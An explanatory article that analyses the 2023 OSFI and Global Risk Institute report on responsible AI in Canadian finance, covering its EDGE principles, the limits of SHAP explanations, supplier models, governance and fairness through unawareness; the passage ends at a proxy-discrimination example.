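# "A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI": the 2023 FIFAI report and its EDGE principles

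## What is the report, who produced it and what authority does it have?

*A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI* is a 52-page report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Canadian banks, insurers and pension funds, and on ways of managing the risks. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) and the Global Risk Institute in Financial Services (GRI) released it together on April 17, 2023. OSFI is the federal regulator of the soundness of banks, insurers and federal private pension plans, and GRI is a non-profit organisation in Toronto. The full title, *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence: A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI* (2023), begins with the name of the series of four workshops that OSFI and GRI held and the report summarises. The series is usually called FIFAI.

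Most of the report falls under four headings, Explainability, Data, Governance and Ethics, which OSFI and GRI call the "EDGE principles". A further chapter deals with regulation. The introduction has a short rationale for each letter:

- Explainability lets an institution deepen its customers' trust, since customers who understand the reason for a decision can work towards their financial goals.
- Data lets an institution tailor its products and services, detect more fraud, analyse risk better, run more efficiently and make better decisions.
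- Governance helps an institution realise the potential of AI by giving it the right culture, tools and frameworks.
- Ethics encourages an institution to consider the wider effects of its AI systems on society, and to choose consciously what part it wants to play.

These are reasons a bank might want each thing, not definitions or instructions. The Global Risk Institute came closer to defining one of them in its news release (2023), where explainability means that customers and others can understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions.

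### The two publishers, and what a guideline is

OSFI is a prudential regulator, so its main concern is whether institutions stay solvent. It dates from 1987, and its task is to protect depositors, policyholders, creditors and pension plan members while leaving institutions free to compete and take reasonable risks. In its 2022–23 annual report, OSFI said it supervised 373 financial institutions and 1,180 pension plans and had just over 1,000 staff. Most of its funding comes from charges on those institutions and plans. It does not handle consumer issues, which are the responsibility of other federal and provincial agencies.

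Financial industry leaders and the governments of Canada and Ontario founded GRI in 2011. According to The Global Treasurer's *Risk*, each government contributed C$1 million a year for ten years, and private donors pledged a combined total of more than C$2 million a year. By 2023 GRI had 45 government and corporate members from banking, insurance, credit unions, asset management and pensions. The report is therefore the joint work of a regulator and a membership body whose members include regulated firms. This is not improper, since OSFI would struggle to learn how banks build models without asking them, but it means the report is not an outside assessment of the industry.

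OSFI approaches AI mainly through model risk, which is the risk of loss or other harm to an institution from the design, development, deployment or use of a model. For example, a bank might train a credit-scoring model on data from prosperous years and then lend too freely as a recession begins. Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions* lists legal exposure and damage to reputation, as well as financial loss, among the possible harms.

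When OSFI wants institutions to manage a risk in a certain way over the long term, it normally issues a guideline. A guideline is not a law, but OSFI expects institutions to follow it, as the regulator explains in *Guidelines and regulatory notices*, and its supervisors use it to judge whether an institution is managing risk properly. An institution that ignores one may face closer scrutiny. The guideline on model risk is Guideline E-23, which in April 2023 covered only deposit-takers. The FIFAI report does not have a guideline's authority. OSFI files it under "Artificial intelligence" on its list of *Reports and publications*, which also includes annual reports, audits and a fees report.

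### From three principles to four

OSFI had already proposed three principles for AI in *Developing Financial Sector Resilience in a Digital World*, a discussion paper on technology risk. It published the paper in 2020, a year after its September 2019 survey of a selection of banks and insurers about their use of AI in modelling. The principles appeared in a chapter on "advanced analytics", OSFI's term for AI, machine learning and similar methods. Soundness meant that a model is "accurate, reliable, auditable and fair by design". Explainability meant being able to understand and describe how a model works and to explain its results meaningfully to the people concerned. Accountability meant that an institution brings AI into its existing risk management and assigns clear roles and responsibilities for it.

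OSFI made no firm proposals at that point. It asked 18 questions and reported receiving more than 50 submissions from institutions, industry associations, technology companies and consultants (OSFI, 2021). Respondents broadly supported a principles-based approach and wanted OSFI to use its existing guidance first. More industry surveys followed, along with detailed studies of selected institutions and exchanges with research centres. OSFI and GRI mention this work in the FIFAI report but unfortunately print none of its results, which would have been the closest thing to hard evidence of what Canadian institutions were doing with AI.

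The Rotman School of Management in Toronto then provided the space for the workshops. The report gives no dates for them. In the first publication of the successor series, *FIFAI II*, OSFI places the original forum in 2022, but the exact days do not seem to be on record.

According to the news release, the forum's discussions "led to the development of the EDGE principles", which suggests that EDGE is what the participants concluded. But according to the report's introduction, participants chose the four topics in the first workshop as the areas that mattered most for AI models. The topics then shaped the later workshops, so by this account EDGE began as an agenda.

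The agenda kept explainability as a heading from the 2020 principles and broadened accountability into governance, which also covers culture, tools, staffing and risk appetite. Data became a main heading, whereas in 2020 OSFI had covered it in a separate chapter as a foundation for cyber security, AI and dealings with outside suppliers. Ethics was a new heading, but OSFI had already included fairness as one component of soundness. It had described fairness as primarily a conduct risk, meaning a risk in how a firm treats its customers, which could lead to reputational and legal trouble for the firm.

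Soundness no longer has its own heading. The report covers fairness in the ethics chapter and validation under governance. It mentions accuracy and reliability mostly in passing, for instance in a list of points on which different jurisdictions' approaches align. This gap is strange for a forum that a prudential regulator convened, because whether a model works, and keeps working, is the part of model risk that a bank can measure most directly. Participants may have taken soundness for granted, since large banks have been validating models for years. But that can't be the whole explanation, because data and governance are both among the EDGE principles, even though OSFI and GRI write in their conclusions that these too had long been part of institutions' frameworks.

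In 2022, the year of the workshops, OSFI was planning its own guidance around an older set of terms than the forum's. Its letter that year, *Proposed Revisions to Guideline E-23 on Model Risk Management*, grouped the changes it was considering under soundness, accountability and explainability.

### Who was in the room

The list at the back of the report names 57 participants from 32 organisations. About a quarter came from the hosts, with ten from OSFI and four from GRI. Five of Canada's six largest banks (BMO, CIBC, Royal Bank, Scotiabank and TD) sent 13 people in total. Participants also came from the insurers Manulife, Sun Life, Intact and Northbridge, and from the pension funds OMERS and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board. The public bodies included the Bank of Canada, the federal deposit insurer, the agency that tracks money laundering, and regulators from Ontario and British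 Columbia. Academics came from the University of Toronto and Western University, and researchers from the Vector Institute, an AI research centre.

The report separately lists speakers from outside Canadian finance. Andrew Moore ran Google's cloud AI business. David Heike of JPMorgan Chase and Agus Sudjianto of Wells Fargo, both senior figures in risk modelling, spoke on explainability, and David Palmer of the US Federal Reserve spoke on governance. An official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore contributed by interview. Carole Piovesan, managing partner of a law firm, is the only speaker listed under ethics.

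Neither list includes a consumer organisation, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (the federal body responsible for protecting bank customers), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner or Quebec's financial regulator. The Quebec regulator's absence is awkward because participants asked for consistency between federal and provincial rules. The report has no account of how OSFI and GRI chose whom to invite, so it is unclear whether these bodies declined or were not invited.

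OSFI's remit may explain why nobody present had the job of speaking for customers, as it does not cover consumer matters. But the participants then chose themes that are largely consumer matters: what explanation a rejected borrower should get, what counts as fair treatment, and what a customer has really consented to. On those questions, the report contains the views of firms, public officials, academics and advisers. Their views may still be right, but they are weaker evidence of what customers want than of what institutions find workable.

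The bodies missing from the first forum were well known. OSFI already sat with the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada on the federal committee that shares supervisory information. According to law student Isabelle Savoie's *Mitigating risks & maximizing benefits*, the privacy commissioner had told the Department of Finance in 2019 that AI in financial services was an area "requiring more attention". The second forum included the consumer agency, which co-hosted a workshop with GRI in November 2025. The agency's *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence workshop* (2025) reports that more than 55 representatives attended, including some from consumer advocacy groups.

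### What counts as evidence in it

The report summarizes conversations and includes some outside research in boxes and endnotes. OSFI and GRI published no votes, tallies of opinion or survey of the participants. The report's figure on how many institutions have a central AI team comes from a survey by the Institute of International Finance, an international industry association. At the second forum, by contrast, OSFI and its partners handed out a questionnaire and published the results as percentages.

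Readers can still judge the level of agreement from the report's wording. Phrases like "all forum participants agreed" indicate firm agreement, "broadly agreed" and "generally agreed" indicate slightly weaker agreement, and "divided" and "split" indicate open disagreement. For instance, participants split over whether the team that validates a model should join at the start of its development. Some expected this to catch problems earlier, while others worried that it would weaken governance, since validators are supposed to judge the model independently. "Many", "several", "some" and "a few" fall between agreement and open disagreement. A few participants advised avoiding AI models from outside suppliers wherever possible. The report lists 57 names but gives no counts, so "several" could mean five people or twenty.

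It is harder to identify the source of the report's many unattributed statements, in which something "could be a good practice" or "was suggested". Such a statement might record a workshop's consensus, one person's remark, or a thought the writing team added afterwards. It deserves less weight than one attributed to participants.

The executive summary needs to be read more cautiously than the chapters because it leaves out some of their hedging. In the ethics chapter, leaving personal attributes such as sex out of a model is "one approach" to preventing discrimination, but in the summary it is "the current approach". The summary also omits one of the governance chapter's five characteristics of good governance, that governance should reflect the risk of each use.

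In their foreword, Angie Radiskovic of OSFI and Sonia Baxendale of GRI describe only one message as "unanimous", the desire for collaboration across disciplines. The participants had been invited to collaborate, so this was probably the easiest point for them to agree on.

### The disclaimer, and what it means for a bank

According to a disclaimer on the report's contents page, the content reflects "views and insights from FIFAI speakers and participants" and should not be read as guidance from OSFI or any other regulator, "currently or in the future". OSFI went further in a later article, *The key to keeping financial industry AI safe and effective*, stating that the content also does not represent the views of the speakers' and participants' organisations, expressly including OSFI and GRI. So listing a Federal Reserve official among the speakers does not make anything in the report a Federal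 Reserve position.

Suppose a bank wants to use an opaque model for lending decisions and generate explanations afterwards with a separate technique. Some FIFAI participants were comfortable with this approach, while others preferred models whose workings a person can read directly. Neither view is an OSFI rule, so the bank cannot cite the first as permission to use the model, and an OSFI supervisor cannot cite the second to fault the bank. In April 2023, the bank's obligations came from privacy and human rights law and the 2017 version of Guideline E-23.

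Institutions still had good reason to read the report. In it, OSFI and GRI announced that a draft of a new E-23 would appear later that year. One of the participants was Romana Mizdrak, whose team at OSFI reviews and approves the models that institutions use to calculate regulatory capital. The report gave a fair indication of the questions that people in roles like hers had been hearing and might start to ask. The words "in the future" only rule out treating the report as guidance that had yet to take effect.

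OSFI describes most of its guidelines as principles-based, and those guidelines set expectations, but the EDGE principles do not. A testable rule needs at least someone who must act and a way to check whether they have. The 2020 definition of soundness partly met this standard, because an auditor can check whether a model is accurate and whether it leaves an audit trail. "Data" has no comparable test, so it is hard to say what a bank would have to do to breach it. The EDGE principles work as headings for topics a bank should discuss, without specifying what it should decide.

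Promoters of the EDGE principles sometimes expected more of them than the report provides. At a GRI event in June 2023, Mizdrak said the principles help institutions evaluate AI systems through a consistent approach to assessing risks and benefits (Global Risk Institute, 2023). But the report contains no scoring method or checklist to produce that consistency, so two banks could apply it conscientiously, reach opposite decisions about the same model, and each find a passage to support its decision.

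## What does the report say about explainability and data?

In the explainability chapter, the participants came closest to a method for deciding something. All of them agreed that the amount of explanation a model needs depends on several factors, which OSFI and GRI set out as four questions:

- What needs explaining? It could be one prediction or the whole model. It could also be whether the AI system made the decision or only assisted a person.
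- Who needs the explanation? An answer that satisfies a customer may be too thin for a data scientist who is looking for errors.
- How material is the use? Credit decisions and capital calculations need more explanation than marketing or chatbots.
- How complex is the model? Nobody can explain much about some very complex models, which may make them unsuitable for certain uses.

These four questions are sensible, and *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites them. That paper was written for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. But the questions can conflict. A capital model may need a full explanation because so much depends on it, yet be too complex for anyone to explain fully. The questions do not settle whether a bank may use such a model.

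### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanation

An inherently interpretable model has workings that a person can read directly. In a small decision tree, for example, a loan officer can follow the branches from the applicant's income and debts to the decision. A large neural network is opaque by comparison, so a bank that uses one needs a separate technique, called post-hoc explanation, to account for its output afterwards.

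Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a refused loan, and a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. A data scientist may be able to give a local explanation without understanding the model well enough to give a global one.

OSFI and GRI name two post-hoc techniques, LIME and SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes small changes to an applicant's data, records how the opaque model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

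Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income and debt alone, and the average applicant scores 50. With this applicant's income and other people's debts, the average score is 60. With this applicant's debt and other people's incomes, it is 40. With both of the applicant's own figures it is 45, which is the applicant's actual score. The effect of each input depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
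|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = +10 | 45 − 60 = −15 |
| Debt, then income | 45 − 40 = +5 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average | +7.5 | −12.5 |

The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders. Here the values are +7.5 for income and −12.5 for debt, which add up to −5, the difference between 45 and 50.

A refused customer learns from this that debt counted against the application, that income counted in its favour, and that debt mattered more, but not what the pass mark was or how much debt to repay to reach it. Clearing the debt would not necessarily add 12.5 points, because that figure comes from a comparison with other applicants and would change with a different comparison group. The customer also cannot tell from the numbers whether the model is right to treat debt as it does. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to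 the Real World* (2026), a single SHAP value does not represent how a model makes its predictions, so anyone who wants to understand the model has to look at several.

Customers may find a counterfactual explanation more useful, which identifies the smallest change that would have altered the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling someone that their mortgage would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower.

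### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Participants were divided on opaque models. Some would choose interpretable models and spend their time and money on improving the data, and several thought these models could then perform about as well as opaque ones. Others were comfortable with post-hoc explanations of their high-performing opaque models. "Many" would let an opaque model make decisions as long as controls kept it within limits set in advance. Judging by the report's wording, this last position probably had the most support.

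The report devotes a box to the case for interpretable models made by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models, instead of building interpretable ones, is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm. According to OSFI and GRI, Rudin also thinks that the most accurate model often need not be opaque. Even in computer vision, where deep learning brought large gains, designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

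Better data would help opaque models too, which weakens the participants' point about data. A fair test gives both types of model the same data. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, did this with loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained three models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. One of their measures was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5.

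XGBoost, a popular opaque method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, scored 0.669. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which learns a separate, inspectable curve for each input, scored 0.674. Logistic regression, the industry's standard method, scored 0.665. The EBM did nearly as well with ten inputs as with more than 80. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune these models extensively, so a bank that tuned XGBoost carefully might get a higher score.

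In other studies, opaque models were more accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which ensembles (combinations of many models) gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, roughly ten times the gap between XGBoost and logistic regression in the Lending Club test. But the benchmark predates the EBM by four years, so it can't show how much accuracy today's interpretable models would lose. The loss may also vary by field. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate, but only to a limited extent.

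For ordinary credit data, Rudin's view looks strong enough that a bank should at least try an interpretable model first and measure any loss in performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. They would still allow a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. Their safeguards include frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions.

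Those circuit breakers resemble the operating limits that many FIFAI participants wanted. Such limits can catch a model that suddenly approves everyone or quotes an absurd price, but they are much less likely to catch one that refuses the wrong applicants while its overall refusal rate stays normal.

### How far can a bank rely on post-hoc methods?

A bank that chooses an opaque model needs accurate explanations of the model's predictions. OSFI and GRI cite research that found the explanation techniques LIME and SHAP can miss bias in a model. They also warn that different techniques can explain the same prediction differently, and suggest that institutions validate the explaining model as well as the opaque one.

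More recent research has found that even a single technique can give conflicting explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and applicants. In their example of a refused loan, the top three reasons on one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. On another run, for the same decision, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

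SHAP's explanations can change between runs because exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. Two inputs have two possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. There are shortcuts, but the versions of SHAP in this study still estimate the values from samples, including a sample of other people to stand in for the average applicant. On one large credit dataset, with one type of neural network and a sample of 100 people, the top reason differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On a smaller German credit dataset, the usual top reason stayed first at least about 96% of the time.

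A larger sample would probably help, but computing a single set of explanations for 9,000 cases already took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A bank could also reuse the same sample so that a customer always got the same answer, but this would hide the disagreement without making the answer more reliable.

Calculating SHAP scores exactly would not solve everything either. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a tiny model with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is yes, the output is always 1. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no. When both inputs are yes, changing the second would make no difference, so only the first matters. Yet SHAP gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. SHAP measures contributions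 relative to an average and was never meant to predict the effect of a change, but that effect is usually what a refused customer wants to know.

Correlated inputs also cause problems. Schwartz and colleagues point out that SHAP sometimes gives one of two closely related inputs a positive value and the other a negative one. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that the strongest and weakest predictors tended to keep stable SHAP rankings across different models, while the rankings of other predictors varied much more. A bank's explanation may therefore be more reliable when it names one dominant reason than when it lists several.

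Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted way to check whether an explanation is correct. They think regulators may have to require several explanation methods for complex models. This would expose disagreements between the methods, but someone at the bank would still have to choose which explanation to send to the customer.

### The GDPR and the right to explanation

OSFI and GRI overstate what the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires when they write that it gives a "right to explanation" for all decisions made by automated systems. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It would not normally cover a system that chooses which savings account to advertise, or a loan decision in which an employee really weighs the model's score against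 other evidence.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. It gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Recital 71, in the preamble, does mention an explanation, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In April 2023, it was therefore debatable whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

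The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has since settled that point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such a decision, and it tied this right to the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

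The report correctly said that the right exists, nearly two years before the court confirmed it, but was wrong about how far it extends. The ruling binds a Canadian bank only where the GDPR applies to the bank. Still, the ruling is a useful guide to what customers need, and the explanation the court described is much closer to the mortgage example than to a list of Shapley values.

### Disclosure and trust

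Participants generally agreed that institutions should tell customers when they are dealing with AI. OSFI and GRI cite the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which already requires such a notice. They suggest that a good disclosure is concise, simple, relevant, intuitive and practical. It should use plain language and a logical order, suit its readers' background, and include examples and recommendations where appropriate.

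The report also describes three risks of disclosing too much. Details that look harmless could help someone attack the institution's computer systems. Knowledge of a model's training data could help an attacker "poison" the model by feeding in false data so that it learns the wrong thing. Competitors could also copy what the institution discloses.

These are good reasons not to publish a model's design or data sources, but not to withhold the grounds for a refusal from the person concerned, who can do little damage by knowing that their debts were too high. OSFI and GRI do not separate the two cases and advise companies to strike a balance. In the EU, by contrast, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see, according to the CJEU's summary of the ruling,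 *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The explainability chapter is also more cautious about trust than the report's introduction, which says that explanations deepen it. The chapter says that trust also depends on accuracy and freedom from bias, and that an explanation can lower trust if the customer disagrees with it or finds it hard to understand. Lower trust is sometimes warranted. For example, if a bank refuses a loan because of a debt the customer repaid last year, the customer should trust the decision less after hearing the reason, and can then ask the bank to correct the record.

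### Data inside the institution

The data chapter deals with errors like that one. OSFI and GRI describe good data as accurate, reliable, complete, representative, consistent and compliant with regulations. AI makes this harder because models can use so much data of so many types. One of their examples is a customer's comment, "I am not happy with the service", which is of little use without knowing which service the customer meant. Financial terms can be ambiguous too. The "notional amount" of a transaction can mean the original amount or one adjusted for exchange rates or accrued interest. When several people or suppliers label training examples, they may apply different standards, so the report recommends clear rules for labelling and for tracing where data came from.

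A bank that retrains a model several times on changing data may also lose track of which data produced which version. It would then struggle to reproduce an old decision, let alone explain it. For systems that react to live data, OSFI and GRI recommend human involvement and an offline model that can take over if the system behaves unexpectedly.

Data also tends to sit in silos, separate stores that different parts of an institution keep for themselves. Andrew Moore told the forum that Google had to integrate thousands of databases while building a tool to detect money laundering. His experience suggests that a method that works well at a technology company may be much harder to use in a bank, however good the model is.

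Participants saw some promise in synthetic data, which are computer-generated records that supplement or replace real ones. Stuart Davis, who oversaw financial crime risk at Scotiabank, said synthetic data could be a good alternative when privacy rules prevent a bank from giving real data to a partner. It may also help with gaps and imbalances in datasets. But participants noted that the research was at an early stage, and that a model could perform badly if trained on synthetic data that lacked real-world complexity.

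The report says that when a model uses data from several business areas, each area is accountable for its own data, and the team that builds the model should make sure the data it uses is correct and complete. This division can be hard to apply because the modelling team may not know what a field like "notional amount" means to the people who filled it in, and those people may not know how the model uses it. The team also needs permission from each area, which can slow development.

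Participants acknowledged that the benefits of investing in data strategy are hard to quantify, so these projects can lose out to projects that make money sooner. This is a problem for the participants who wanted interpretable models with better data, because their approach depends on this spending.

### Models and data from outside suppliers

A bank can't explain a model without knowing its details, which suppliers often keep secret to protect their intellectual property. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models.

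One remedy FIFAI participants discussed was for institutions to write explainability requirements into their procurement terms, but some expected suppliers to refuse unless every institution asked for the same thing. Another was for an independent body to certify models, but no established framework for this existed. A general certificate would also mean little for a model that a supplier adapts to each client and use. Participants worried that a certifying body could become a monopoly and stifle innovation, or that the quality of certification could slip.

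Another proposal was to send information about a supplier's model directly to the regulator, case by case, so that the regulator could verify the model's integrity. OSFI and GRI record no objections, though some are obvious. Reviewing suppliers' models one at a time would require many specialists at OSFI, and banks might treat a completed review as an endorsement. A review alone would also not give customers an explanation.

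Participants agreed that the industry could adopt consistent standards for suppliers' models, similar to accreditation by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These voluntary standards would avoid the need for a compulsory certificate, but following them would not guarantee regulatory approval. A few participants preferred to avoid outside models altogether, but elsewhere in the report, OSFI and GRI call the use of third-party products inevitable, especially for smaller institutions.

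Regulators abroad disagree on how to treat models that firms do not fully understand. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. US guidance allows banks to rely more on testing how the model responds to different inputs and on comparing it with other models. Japan's regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate a model on the best information available. The Emirati rule is clearer, but if half of UK firms only partly understand their AI, a strict version would rule out much of what the industry already uses.

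Data bought from a supplier raises similar problems. If the supplier has a data breach, it may be unclear how far the institution is responsible, and its reputation could suffer even if the supplier is to blame. It is also hard for an institution to verify that a supplier collected the data properly, for example with the consent of the people it describes.

One suggestion was a "nutritional label" for each dataset, listing key facts such as when, how and for what purpose the supplier collected the data. OSFI and GRI mention no drawbacks, but the supplier would presumably fill in the label itself, and an institution reading it couldn't tell a false statement about consent from a true one. Audits or penalties would therefore be needed to keep labels accurate. Participants generally agreed that regulators should set very clear rules on which third-party data institutions may use and how much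 checking each case requires.

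## What does the report say about governance and ethics?

Someone in a bank has to decide whether to trust a supplier's data label, use an opaque model or refuse a customer. Governance is the set of structures and practices through which an institution makes such decisions, holds people accountable for them and checks the results. FIFAI participants named five characteristics of good AI governance:

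- It covers the whole organisation. Staff should know the basics of AI, and senior managers and the board should understand its benefits, risks and limitations.
- Roles are clear. The institution defines who is accountable for the data, the model and its outcomes, and who approves which risks.
- It includes a defined risk appetite, meaning the amount and type of risk the institution is willing to take. AI may call for an update, because it can increase cyber risk and dependence on suppliers.
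- Effort matches the risk of each use, as with the amount of explanation a model needs.
- It is flexible enough to change as the institution gains experience and new techniques appear.

Almost all of this would apply to any risk a bank takes, which fits the participants' main conclusion on governance. They "broadly agreed" that extending existing controls was better than developing new procedures just for AI. OSFI and GRI credit this view to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022), from a similar forum in the UK. The view is sensible because banks already have processes for approving models, and a separate AI process would invite arguments over whether a given model counts as AI.

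A bank that extends its existing controls to AI also carries over their faults. OSFI and GRI warn that governance can become a "check the box" exercise, in which staff complete every element of a framework whether or not it is relevant and lose sight of the risks. For example, a reviewer could fill in every field of a form designed for older models without asking whether the training data included enough recent immigrants.

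### The controls on one credit model

Suppose a bank builds a model to score applicants for small personal loans. It first adds the model to its inventory of all the models it uses. OSFI and GRI suggest that a sophisticated inventory also records how models depend on each other. The entry might note that a second model uses the score to set interest rates and that a third explains refusals. If developers change the scoring model, they know to check the other two.

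Next, the bank gives the model a risk rating, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. Institutions usually base the rating on the money at stake and the complexity of the method and infrastructure. On those criteria, a simple model for small loans might be rated low risk, even if it turns away thousands of people a year. Participants therefore thought that an AI model's rating should also reflect its impact on customers. The reason they gave was that harm to customers could damage the bank's reputation. That concern is natural in a prudential regulator's forum, but a bank that followed this reasoning strictly could give a harmful model a low rating if nobody was likely to notice the harm.

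A traditional model review committee has senior people from the teams that develop, validate and use the model. The report includes a diagram of a broader team with ten functions: model developers, data stewards, model validators, model users, deployment specialists, ongoing monitoring, cybersecurity, compliance, legal and ethics. For the loan model, the data stewards might check the income records, and the legal team might review the grounds for refusal. The diagram is only an example, and it doesn't show who decides if, say, the ethics team objects to a model that the legal team has cleared.

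Validators, who did not build the model, then test it before the bank uses it. Participants agreed that any open-source code in the model would also need an independent review if the use is high-risk. After launch, the bank monitors the model, and does so more often if the model makes decisions without a person. OSFI and GRI recommend monitoring fairness in a similar way to performance. They also point out that models a bank approved before it introduced fairness reviews may never have had one.

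### Who does the work

In a centralised structure, one specialist team ranks proposed uses of AI and approves models before launch. The report cites a 2020 Institute of International Finance survey in which 35% of financial institutions had such a team, though the figure is too old to describe banks today. A smaller institution with low-risk uses of AI may leave accountability with the business unit that uses the tool. In a hybrid structure, a coordinating team brings together the people relevant to each use.

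Any of these structures needs people who can challenge the developers. Banks tend to hire AI specialists to build models, so validators and auditors may know less about AI than the people whose work they check. The report suggests training staff and rotating them between these functions.

Participants disagreed about whether validators should join a project at the start, a question this skills gap also affects. Early involvement suits "agile" development, in which a team builds and revises a model in short cycles. To keep the final judgement independent, a bank could have one validator advise the developers and another assess the finished model. But both would need to understand the model, and some banks may struggle to find even one validator who does.

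### The Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The most concrete tool in the governance chapter is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment from the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments. Benoit Deshaies of the Secretariat presented it to the forum. Departments must use it for automated decisions, but banks don't have to.

According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers determine the system's impact level. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish the results before putting the system into production, meet the requirements for that level, and update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. Projects at level 2 or higher also need peer review, according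 to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

A form with 106 questions could easily become the box-ticking exercise that participants feared, especially since departments assess themselves. Publication and peer review reduce that risk because outsiders can spot careless answers. A bank could adapt the questionnaire, which has an open licence, but it would lose much of the benefit without the outside scrutiny.

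### Law, ethics and organisational values

The UK forum preferred existing frameworks. But according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum*, members thought AI ethics might need a new one because some of the problems were new and existing staff often had no experience with ethical issues.

OSFI and GRI do not propose a full framework for ethics, but they separate three tests, drawn as a pyramid. Law is at the top because every institution in Canada has to obey it. Ethics comes next, meaning values that Canadians generally accept but have not written into law. The organisation's own values are at the bottom. A decision can pass one test and fail another; for instance, a bank may lawfully market a product only to certain groups, and some people will still find this unfair.

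The same data can also be acceptable for one purpose but not another. Travel history can help a bank detect fraud, since a card payment in Lisbon looks less suspicious if the customer has just flown there. But using it to judge creditworthiness is questionable, because travel history may have little to do with whether someone repays a loan, and using it could discriminate against certain people, such as those who often visit family abroad.

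This is a useful example, but the pyramid would not help much with a harder case. It has no method for finding out what Canadians generally accept, and no rule for when a bank's values conflict with that.

### Consent, recourse and ethics roles

Participants coined the term "consent drift" for when a customer agrees to let a bank use data for one purpose and, over time, the bank starts using it for another. For example, a customer might agree to the use of travel records against fraud, and years later the bank might feed them into a credit model. OSFI and GRI conclude that institutions need to manage consent continuously instead of collecting it once.

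The report also calls for consent documents that are short and easy to understand. These would help, but the report acknowledges the harder problem that harmless pieces of data can have unintended implications when combined. Customers can hardly foresee these implications when they sign, even if the form is short. Digital forms make the problem worse because there is often no employee to ask.

The report says little about recourse, a customer's means of challenging a decision. Carole Piovesan, the lawyer who spoke on ethics, named the right to challenge a decision as a value that technology should not subvert. The chapter calls for recourse that is "efficient and effective", but omits details that would matter a great deal to a refused borrower: who should hear a complaint, how quickly, and whether that person could overturn the model's decision.

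Participants suggested that institutions appoint a Chief Ethics Officer or Chief Trust Officer, and that a new professional designation require training in ethics, as Singapore's Chartered Engineer for AI does. They also suggested that professional bodies set ethical standards, as the Canadian Institute of Actuaries has done for its members. The actuaries' approach seems the best model because their standards come from outside the employer. An ethics officer may not change many decisions if the bank can dismiss them and they have no power to stop a model.

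### Fairness through unawareness

Banks often try to prevent discrimination by leaving protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, out of their models, an approach called "fairness through unawareness". OSFI and GRI warn that this can fail because other variables act as proxies for the omitted attributes.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 80 live in district 1 and 20 in district 2. In group B, 20 live in district 1 and 80 in district 2. The bank's model uses the district but not the group. It approves 70% of each group's applicants in district 1 and 40% in district 2.

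| | Approved in district 1 | Approved in district 2 | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 of 100 |
| Group B | 14 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 46 of 100 |

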